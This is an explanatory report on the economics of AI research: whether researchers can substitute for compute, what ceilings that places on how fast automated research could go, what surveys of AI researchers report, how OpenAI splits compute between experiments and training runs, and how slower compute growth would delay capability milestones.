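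Laboratories have spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages, and the two versions lead to different explanations of this shift. In the version that uses the price of compute, which was falling, laboratories appear to have chosen to use chips in place of people. In the version that uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising faster than wages, they probably spent a growing share on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

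The estimates differ by much more than the standard error of either. Whitfill and Wu put those errors at 0.66 for the first and 0.42 for the second, after allowing for mistakes in the data. All their robustness checks gave similar results, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model.

The data are also weak. The headcounts include people in sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

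That assumption is especially damaging to the second version. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong. It also means that research compute and training compute differ only by a constant factor of three. Once the calculation controls for training compute, relative prices can explain only changes in headcount. The estimate near zero therefore shows that headcount hardly responded to relative prices, which is weak evidence about whether good researchers could make up for missing experiments.

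The first version has better data, but controlling for training compute completely changes the result, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. With a labour weight of 0.33, the first estimate implies that the transfer raises research effort by about 7 per cent, while the second implies that it lowers effort by up to 12.5 per cent.

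### A ceiling on speed

If the elasticity is below 1, hiring more researchers without buying more compute can speed up research only up to a limit. Tom Davidson calculates this limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note about a hypothetical laboratory with an unlimited supply of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips.

The limit exists because the exponent on labour is negative when σ is below 1, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and research effort approaches γ^(σ/(σ−1)) times its original level. With equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of 0.71, that is 0.5^(−2.5), or about six. Even with infinitely many researchers, algorithms would improve only about six times as fast as now, and the pace would then fall as ideas became harder to find.

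Davidson gives equal weight to labour and compute. The last column of the table shows the result if compute has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.67 | 4× | 2.3× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 8× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 15× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |
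| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A small change in the elasticity can raise or lower the ceiling substantially, and so can a change in the weights. A laboratory that gives up chips to pay for researchers also lowers its ceiling. If it cuts compute by an eighth, every figure in the table falls by an eighth.

Economists' estimates of this elasticity for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and a well-known study of American manufacturing found 0.7. Davidson thinks the elasticity is higher for AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. Researchers with few chips could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early, which are options with no obvious equivalent in a factory. Over time, a laboratory could also reorganise its work around whichever input was plentiful. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also run more experiments on models of a given ability.

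He also answers the argument about near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen. If these experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is little sign that it has. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't show that the elasticity is close to 1, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute both grew enormously over the same period, which could have made up for some of the loss.

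Davidson also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given what a laboratory could do with unlimited brainpower. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers, and suggests that a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling instead. The argument is also weaker if compute has more weight than he assumes. With two thirds of the weight on compute, an elasticity of 0.83 already gives a ceiling below 10, so anyone who finds such ceilings implausible would have to assume a higher elasticity.

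Davidson warns against relying on the manufacturing estimates because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. This is a serious problem for predicting the effect of millions of AI researchers, but it matters less for the budget example, where the ratio of researchers to compute rises 1.7-fold.

### Why a balanced budget leaves little to gain

Ho and Whitfill's exponent and Whitfill and Wu's elasticities both depend on the assumption that laboratories already divide their research money sensibly. If they do, a laboratory would gain little by dividing it differently.

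A laboratory that wants to get its research as cheaply as possible will shift spending between chips and researchers until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity then equals its share of spending. So if the best budget is 80% chips and 20% researchers, the labour exponent must be 0.2.

With that exponent, moving one unit from chips to researchers lowers research effort by 0.03 per cent, and moving 10 units lowers it by 2.5 per cent. The loss grows roughly with the square of the transfer, so a small move in either direction has almost no effect on research effort. Economists say such a move has no first-order effect.

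Ho and Whitfill derived their exponent by assuming that OpenAI had the right balance between researchers and chips, so the exponent alone cannot show that OpenAI should have hired more people and bought fewer chips. The transfer in the budget example produces a gain only because the imaginary laboratory spends a larger share on compute than they estimated for OpenAI. If the laboratory started from a budget of 67 and 33, the same transfer would lower its research effort by 2 per cent.

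By the same reasoning, the 26 per cent gain implies that the laboratory was making a very large mistake. If the labour exponent were 0.67 and the laboratory could hire freely at current pay, it should spend 67 units on researchers. Moving the 47 units needed to reach that level would raise its research effort by 68 per cent. A company might misjudge the balance somewhat, but it is hard to believe it would miss a gain that large.

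Laboratories can still get the balance wrong. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a company's spending shows what it believes each input is worth, and those beliefs may be mistaken. A company may also have good reason to own more chips than its researchers need, because it can use them to serve customers when demand rises.

A laboratory wants more capable models or more revenue, and better algorithms are one way to get them. This goal has more effect on how much research it pays for than on how it divides the money between chips and people. Whitfill and Wu model the two decisions separately. The company first chooses an amount of research effort, then looks for the cheapest combination of inputs that will produce it.

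The aim matters more if the money comes from outside the research budget. Suppose the laboratory takes the 10 units from final training runs or from serving customers, and leaves experiment compute at 80. With a labour exponent of 0.33, research effort rises by 14 per cent. Algorithmic progress speeds up, but the company may be no better off, because it valued what it gave up about as much. A government or charity that cared specifically about algorithmic progress could therefore favour a transfer that a well-run company would not choose.

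### The supply of researchers

Actual spending has been moving towards chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

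Staff numbers have also grown quickly, but more slowly than this. Cunningham and colleagues cite total staff growth of two- to threefold a year at frontier laboratories between 2023 and 2025. For OpenAI alone, Ho and Whitfill use a rate equivalent to 2.3-fold a year, while Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold. If compute spending triples in a year and the wage bill doubles, a budget that was 80% compute and 20% wages becomes 86% compute and 14% wages.

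A large transfer probably could not go entirely to new researchers. An eighth of OpenAI's $50 billion is about $6 billion, nearly nine times what the company spent on salaries in 2024. There aren't enough comparable people for it to hire nine times as many at the same pay, so much of the money would be spent bidding for existing researchers.

Epoch AI's GATE model offers a case between hiring freely and hiring nobody. Under its central assumption about hiring, 50 per cent more money would yield only about 15 per cent more research labour. The table shows the change in research effort under the Cobb-Douglas function.

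| What the extra 10 units buy | Labour exponent 0.67 | Labour exponent 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more researchers at the old pay | +26% | +4.5% |
| 15% more research labour, as in GATE | +5% | −4% |
| Higher pay and no more labour | −4% | −9% |

If labour is this hard to expand, the transfer lowers research effort under Ho and Whitfill's estimate. But GATE's figure describes the whole economy, and one laboratory can probably expand faster than the industry because it can recruit from its competitors. The middle row is therefore a better guide to what would happen if every laboratory tried to hire at once.

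Rising pay also complicates the argument from budget shares. A laboratory that must raise everybody's pay to hire one more person will stop hiring early, even if researchers are very productive, so its wage bill understates labour's contribution. With GATE's labour supply, a laboratory that split its budget optimally, with 67 per cent going to compute, would have a labour exponent of about 0.58, not 0.33, which is its wage share. An exponent near 0.6 could therefore be compatible with what laboratories spend. But the transfer would not be a good idea for such a laboratory, because its budget would already take the cost of hiring into account.

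Higher pay might attract better researchers even if it doesn't attract more. Standard estimates treat all researchers as equally good. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. If that is right, a laboratory might gain a lot by replacing average researchers with outstanding ones, but its competitors would lose the people it hired.

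In 2025, Meta offered exceptionally large pay packages to researchers at rival laboratories. The offers showed that Meta considered a few individuals worth an enormous amount of money. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of moving money from compute to labour, because Meta was also spending heavily on data centres and most of the people it recruited already worked on AI. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI loses the research labour that Meta gains. Algorithms across the industry would improve faster only if the researcher became more productive after the move, or if high pay eventually drew new people into the field.

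Research-first companies are closer to the imagined transfer. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out to do research without selling products. Investors' support shows that some of them expect a small, talented team to be valuable, but not how much algorithmic progress such a team makes per unit of spending or how much more it would make with additional compute. Finding that out would require comparing the company's methods with those of larger laboratories at the same scale of training.

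Small laboratories seem to need more than talent. MiniMax and Z.ai can copy some of their larger rivals' ideas, but Epoch AI notes that they still have to pay for experiments.

### When the researchers run on chips

AI systems are starting to do some of the work of researchers, which means that laboratories can buy research labour in the form of compute. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a simple equation:

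L = H + A × K_inf / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, c is the compute one AI researcher initially needs, and A is still the efficiency of algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Moving chips from experiments to AI labour removes the hiring problem, because nobody has to change jobs. The price of that labour also falls as algorithms improve. AI tools may already have added about as much labour as the transfer would. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such reports are hard to interpret, but 1.4 times the labour is close to the 1.5 times that the extra 10 units would buy at the old rate of pay.

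It also becomes practical to ask how far a laboratory could go in replacing experiments with labour. Suppose it gives up nine-tenths of its experiment compute and wants to keep research effort unchanged. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the necessary increase in labour, m, must satisfy

0.1^(1−a) × m^a = 1

which gives m = 10^((1−a)/a). With a labour exponent of 0.67, m is 10^0.49, so about 3.1 times as much labour would be enough. With Ho and Whitfill's actual estimate of 0.33 for labour, m is 10^2.03, or about 107 times as much.

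The elasticity of substitution matters much more here than it did for the transfer of 10 units.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed, labour weight 0.67 | Labour needed, labour weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.7× | 4.6× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.1× | 107× |
| 0.83 | 5.5× | no amount is enough |
| 0.7 | 61× | no amount is enough |

Davidson's ceiling explains the cases where no amount of labour is enough. With an elasticity of 0.83 and two thirds of the weight on compute, even unlimited labour makes research at most eight times as fast, which cannot make up for losing nine-tenths of the compute.

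If AI systems did all the research labour, the laboratory's original budget would put 80 units into chips for experiments and 20 into chips to run AI researchers. If it cut experiments to 8 units and moved the other 72 to AI researchers, it would have 4.6 times as much labour. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, research effort would rise by 30 per cent with a labour exponent of 0.67 and fall by 65 per cent with an exponent of 0.33. With human researchers and GATE's labour supply, the same money would buy only about 1.7 times as much labour, and research effort would fall with either exponent.

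AI labour would make research more vulnerable to a general shortage of chips, because labour and experiments would depend on the same supply and substituting one for the other would offer no protection. With a compute exponent of 0.67, a laboratory with a human staff loses 37 per cent of its research effort if it loses half its experiment compute. If the staff are AI systems and the laboratory loses half of all its chips, labour and experiment compute both halve, and so does research effort.

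Humans still do part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some of which AI systems can do and some of which only people can do. He assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, within a range of 0 to 0.83. If AI systems can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute for running them would raise research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If they can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit rises to several hundred times. The model doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments.

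Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute they already use to run AI systems that do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. Without such data, budget shares will become harder to interpret, because a growing part of what appears as spending on compute may really be spending on research labour.

The labour exponent also affects whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. Better algorithms add AI researchers but no experiment compute, so Ho and Whitfill multiply the returns to research, λ/β, by the labour exponent. Multiplying 1.9, the highest central estimate given earlier for λ/β, by a labour exponent of 0.33 gives about 0.6, below the value of 1 needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration. An exponent of 0.67 gives about 1.3.

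## What AI researchers say when asked to trade one input for another

Data on budgets and prices leave a wide range of possible values for the labour exponent and the elasticity of substitution. Another approach is to ask the people who run the experiments. AI Impacts has done this in large surveys, and Forethought in five long interviews. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, polled researchers to help set the numbers in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

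### Half the researchers, or dearer chips

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade with less of a given input. Each respondent saw three of five questions, chosen at random. One asked them to imagine 500 researchers instead of 1,000, all of the same quality. Another asked them to suppose that computing hardware had become only five times cheaper in ten years, instead of the 20 times given in the question.

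| Input | Imagined change | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | half as much | 71 | 30% |
| Computing cost | a 5-fold fall, not 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Training datasets | half the effort | 71 | 40% |
| Funding | half as much | 68 | 40% |
| Algorithms | half the progress | 59 | 50% |

Cheap computing seems to matter more than researchers in the median answers. Halving the number of researchers would cut progress by 30 per cent, which implies a rough exponent of 0.5 for labour. In the computing question, hardware starts the decade at its real price but ends it four times as expensive as it really was, so on average it is about twice as expensive. That would halve progress, which implies an exponent of about 1 for computing. Labour then has a third of the combined weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

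The answers to the funding question imply a higher labour weight. Halving a laboratory's money roughly halves both its staff and its computing, yet the median loss was only 40 per cent, which implies an exponent of 0.74 for the two inputs together. Labour's exponent of 0.5 is about 70 per cent of that. The survey therefore supports a labour weight of either a third or more than two thirds, close to the two values that gave such different results for the laboratory's budget. Each question had 60 or 70 answers, from overlapping but different groups of people, so the medians cannot show which weight is right.

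The answers to the computing question also reflect more than the effect on research, because more expensive hardware would have meant smaller final models as well as fewer experiments.

The medians for computing and algorithms are hard to reconcile if the two contribute separately to progress. In that case, halving algorithmic progress could reduce overall progress by 50 per cent only if algorithms accounted for all of it, and the same goes for computing. The answers would make sense if each depended heavily on the other, as critics of the half-speed estimate for a compute cap believe. But respondents may simply have reasoned that half the input gives half the output.

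The respondents had little time to answer more carefully. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the organisers expected the whole survey to take about 12 minutes. The sample answers in the questions may also have influenced them. The question about computing offered 75 and 20 per cent, the question about researchers offered 50 and 20 per cent, and the others offered only 20 per cent.

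AI Impacts kept almost all the questions for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and asked about the five inputs again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Researchers again thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most. They thought that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, although algorithms had tied with computing for the largest effect in 2016. The estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

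They also found more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 per cent means that AI would not have advanced at all in a decade with half the input, which is hard to believe for any of the five inputs.

These surveys reach people who publish at academic conferences, and frontier companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024. The organisers think frontier-company staff are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on that round. The 2016 answers are mainly of historical interest, since they concern a decade that ended before the Transformer existed.

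### Nine hundred times the labour

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which would raise research labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have additional chips to run the copies.

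Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. Another said that robotics and some scientific applications need real-world data, and that no amount of thinking can speed up its collection. There was also some doubt about whether so many workers could divide up the research without creating more work for one another.

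Forethought summarises the guesses as progress becoming 2 to 20 times faster. The table converts each person's answers into a speed-up and adds their views on how to get more out of the same compute. The gains from fewer bugs, better design and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better priorities |
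|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× to 3× | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5× to 2× | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | about the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2× to 5× | 2× to 4× | 10× | 10× to 100× |
| 4 | 2.5× to 10× | 2× to 5× | 2× to 5× | very large | little |
| 5 | 3× to 10× | 5% | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% | 5% |

One researcher gave the answer at the upper end of Forethought's range, and the other four gave answers between 1.5 and 10. The researchers also disagreed about whether the effect would last. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to arrive ten times as fast but ten years' worth only about three times as fast, which would make sense if ideas get harder to find. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods.

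Researcher 5's answers show how modest improvements to experiments can accompany a large overall gain. The four improvements multiply to a speedup of about 1.5, so experiments would take about two thirds as long. If experiments now take half of a project's time, and the copies cut the time for coding and everything else to almost nothing, the project would take about a third as long.

The interviewees suggested several ways to get more from experiments. Researchers already test ideas on small models first, and most of the time these tests take is spent coding them, so abundant labour would allow many more. But some methods work only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training with human feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

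Interviewees disagreed more about how much choosing experiments better would help. One thought good researchers already choose well and noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better planning could help a lot.

AI workers could also concentrate on research that needs little compute, such as finding better prompts or building software that helps a model use tools and plan its work. Fine-tuning, a short additional stage of training, used a small fraction of compute and depended more on skilled people, so with AI workers a company could make many more specialised models. One interviewee suggested having the AI workers write high-quality training data for the next model. Another expected the company to have some of its AI workers earn money to buy more chips, which would be a shift from labour back to compute.

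The researchers' guesses fit poorly with a labour exponent of 0.67. With that exponent in the Cobb-Douglas function, 900 times the labour would make research about 95 times as fast. An exponent of 0.33 would make it about nine times as fast, which is at least within the range of the guesses. A low elasticity of substitution could equally explain the low guesses, because it limits how fast research can get when only labour grows.

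This ambiguity makes the interviews a poor guide to small changes, such as whether a laboratory should hire a few more people. Researcher 2 expected 900 times the labour to produce five years of progress in 18 months, a 3.3-fold speed-up. A Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of 0.18 gives that result, but so does a function with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.64. If 10 units of spending move from compute to researchers, as in the earlier example, and the laboratory hires at the old rate of pay, research effort falls by 4 per cent under the Cobb-Douglas function and rises by 12 per cent under the other.

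Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their answers also predate the first reasoning models.

### Ten times more or less compute

The AI Futures Project asked about the effects of having ten times more or ten times less experiment compute, and of having unlimited coding labour. These changes are closer to what a cap or a chip shortage would do.

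The project's model splits research labour into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and better taste makes each one more useful. The central estimate for the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and compute is about 0.87. Each input also has diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much, and ten times the coding labour as about 3.2 times.

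The modellers are 90 per cent confident that unlimited coders would make research between 2 and 201 times as fast. If the true figure is 20, about the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, their other central values imply that research would be 2.7 times slower with a tenth of the experiment compute and 2.5 times faster with ten times as much. The slowdown varies much less than the assumption about coders, from 3.9-fold if the figure is 2 to 2-fold if it is 201.

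A 2.7-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute implies an exponent of about 0.43 for compute. If the exponents of labour and compute add up to one, labour's is 0.57, close to the 0.6 mentioned earlier as an exception to the low figures from budgets. But they needn't add up to one. In the AI Futures model, one per cent more compute yields about 0.41 per cent more experiments, while one per cent more coding labour yields only 0.19 per cent more, so coding labour has a little under a third of the combined weight. So researchers who think they could cope fairly well with less compute may also think that extra colleagues would add little.

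The modellers do not take poll answers at face value. One optional question, which most respondents answered in November 2024, asked how much AI assistance was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. The median answer was 1.2, but the website for the project's scenario *AI 2027* gave 1.05 for December 2024.

Part of the gap arose because the two figures compared current AI with tools from different years. The modellers had also reached 1.05 mostly by their own judgement, with the poll as a check. But one modeller thought the respondents had overestimated the effect, since speeding up work speeds up progress by much less. A programmer who finishes the code a day early may still wait a week for the experiment. Judging from their other answers, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between faster work and faster progress.

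If the respondents were really describing their own productivity, correcting 1.2 to 1.05 amounts to assuming a labour exponent of 0.27, which is within the range implied by Ho and Whitfill's budget figures. The modeller would have corrected the figure less if people had explained how they got from faster work to faster progress. The modeller also expected researchers outside the frontier laboratories to report larger speed-ups, because compute shortages hold up less of their work.

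The samples are tiny. A poll that the project used for its estimates of research taste had 12 respondents, and one of the modellers advised treating its results with great caution. The published description of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its values rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The project's forecasts of what happens when compute stops growing depend on these values.

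A single formula may also fail to cover such extreme cases. The answers describe human researchers with ten times more or less compute, but the model applies them to AI researchers, who might learn to run experiments far more efficiently. Partly because the model omits any shift towards research that needs fewer experiments, one of its forecasters put the probability of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30 per cent, above the model's 26 per cent.

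### Combining the answers into a trade

None of these questions describes a reallocation, in which one input falls as the other rises. Most change a single input. AI Impacts' funding question reduces labour and compute together, and Forethought's scenario multiplies labour while compute keeps growing. A more useful question would be whether a team would get more done with 50% more researchers and 12.5% fewer chips. Researchers could answer it partly from experience, because teams do gain members and lose access to chips.

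Without direct answers, we have to combine separate estimates using a formula. With the AI Futures model's central values and a maximum speed-up of 20 from unlimited coders, moving 10 units from compute to researchers raises research effort by about 2 per cent. Research effort falls by about 6 per cent if the maximum is 2, and rises by about 8 per cent if it is 201. These figures again assume hiring at the old rate of pay.

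## OpenAI's compute budget and a slowdown in its growth

A laboratory also has to divide its compute between experiments and the final training runs of the models it releases. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If so, slower growth in the company's compute would affect its algorithm research as well as the size of its models.

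### Where OpenAI's compute went

Epoch AI relied on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research. It added this to the training cost, for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

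Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs would have cost at cloud prices. It thought GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and it assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, out of roughly $500 million for all the released models.

The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were fairly inaccurate. With every number at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of $5 billion. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute that year, final runs made up an eighth of the total. The documents also relied on projections for the last three months of 2024.

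The rest, loosely called "experiments," covers trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, based on documents from the two companies' stock market listings. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but Z.ai's doesn't. Even MiniMax's share could be as low as 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models.

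More recent figures are less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66 per cent of that went to training, research and internal use, but those categories don't separate final training runs from experiments. When Epoch AI discussed OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026, it still referred to the 2024 estimate for the split.

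### How a simple model would divide the compute

The law of motion for algorithms implies a best split between training and experiments. In the long run, the efficiency of algorithms is proportional to experiment compute raised to the power λ/β, or about 0.95. Effective compute is that efficiency multiplied by training compute. A laboratory that wants as much effective compute as possible should therefore choose the split that maximises

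log(training compute) + 0.95 × log(experiment compute)

The best share for experiments is 0.95 / (1 + 0.95), or 49 per cent.

This attributes all algorithmic progress to experiments. If research labour also contributes, the coefficient on experiments is smaller. Whitfill and colleagues use a labour exponent of 0.67, although that figure is probably the exponent for compute. With that value, the coefficient falls to 0.31 and the best share to 24 per cent. With a labour exponent of 0.33, the best share is 39 per cent.

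| Labour exponent | Coefficient on experiments | Best share for experiments | Gain in effective compute over a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (experiments only) | 0.95 | 49% | 2.9× |
| 0.33 | 0.64 | 39% | 3.6× |
| 0.67 | 0.31 | 24% | 5.0× |

All three shares are far below the 90 per cent that Epoch AI found. If the model were right, OpenAI could have gained five to seven months of ordinary progress by moving compute from experiments to final runs. A 90 per cent share would be best only if the coefficient were 9. The top of the range that Chan and colleagues report for λ/β is 3.2, and a coefficient that high would make the best share 76 per cent.

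OpenAI could be making a large mistake, but the model leaves out several reasons to spend heavily on experiments. A final training run needs many chips in one place, and it cannot last for years because its methods would become outdated. A run that occupies half of a lab's research chips for three months uses only an eighth of the year's research compute.

The model also leaves out what happens after training. A larger AI model usually costs more to run each time a customer uses it, while many algorithmic improvements reduce that cost. Experiments can produce new abilities that a measure of training efficiency doesn't capture, and they reduce the risk of wasting hundreds of millions of dollars on a failed training run.

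Part of the gap may come from how the spending is labelled. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the "experiment" spending went into producing released models, for example by generating their training data. If half of it did, the true split would be 45 per cent experiments and 55 per cent training, which is close to the optimal split in the simplest version of the model.

Experiments use chips less efficiently, but this does not explain the gap. If experiments get half as much computation out of each dollar, the formula loses the same constant at every split, so the best split stays the same.

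### When total compute grows more slowly

A slowdown in the growth of total compute could matter much more than how a laboratory divides it. Whitfill and colleagues modelled such a slowdown in November 2025, measuring capability by METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI agent completes successfully half the time.

Their model has three main assumptions:

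- The time horizon depends only on effective compute, so doubling training compute has the same effect as doubling the efficiency of algorithms.
- Algorithms follow the law of motion described earlier, with experiment compute as the only input. Extra researchers make no difference.
- Training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute.

In the long run, algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Adding the growth of training compute gives

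growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Epsilon (ε) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so multiplying training compute by ten makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

With λ/β at 0.95, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should double every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven-month doubling time METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

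If ε and λ/β stay constant, capability growth is proportional to compute growth. For example, if compute went from quadrupling each year to doubling each year, its growth rate would halve, and the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

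Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in compute, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size fell as the models grew. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 per cent.

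The test included only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR normally does. More importantly, the test covers only the link between training compute and capability. Algorithms hardly change within a family, so the test cannot show whether algorithmic progress would slow if experiment compute grew more slowly.

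### The delays in the original forecast

To estimate future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would match growth from 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then grows more slowly.

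AI agents would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives a year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

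If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, each further increase in capability takes more compute than the one before, and the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon would be seven years rather than two.

However, algorithmic progress would not slow to its new long-run rate immediately. Whitfill and colleagues leave this adjustment period out of their analysis because it is short while compute grows quickly. With λ = 1, the adjustment has a half-life of about six months when experiment compute grows fourfold a year, but a year when compute only doubles. In the example where growth halves, the gradual slowdown would shorten the eventual delays by about six months.

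Whitfill and colleagues give two conditions under which the assumption of constant shares would not affect their result, and they consider both plausible. The first is that experiments and training receive shares close to the 49 and 51 per cent of the simple model, but Epoch AI's figures contradict this. Their result therefore depends on the second, that training and experiment compute grow at similar rates. With a 90 to 10 split, each percentage point by which training compute outgrows experiment compute adds about 0.8 points to the growth of effective compute.

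A laboratory could therefore hide a slowdown for a while by giving more of its compute to final runs. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years in this way. If OpenAI did this for two years while its total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, final runs would rise from 10 to about 52 per cent of its compute, and experiment compute would grow only 1.6-fold a year. New models would keep getting bigger, but algorithm research would slow down more than one would expect from the growth in total compute.

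### Why compute growth might slow

According to Epoch AI's lead-time argument, nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller increase, see how the resulting products sell and then decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer as the projects get bigger.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
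| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, it would rise from $15 billion worth in 2025 to $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay that until about 2035.

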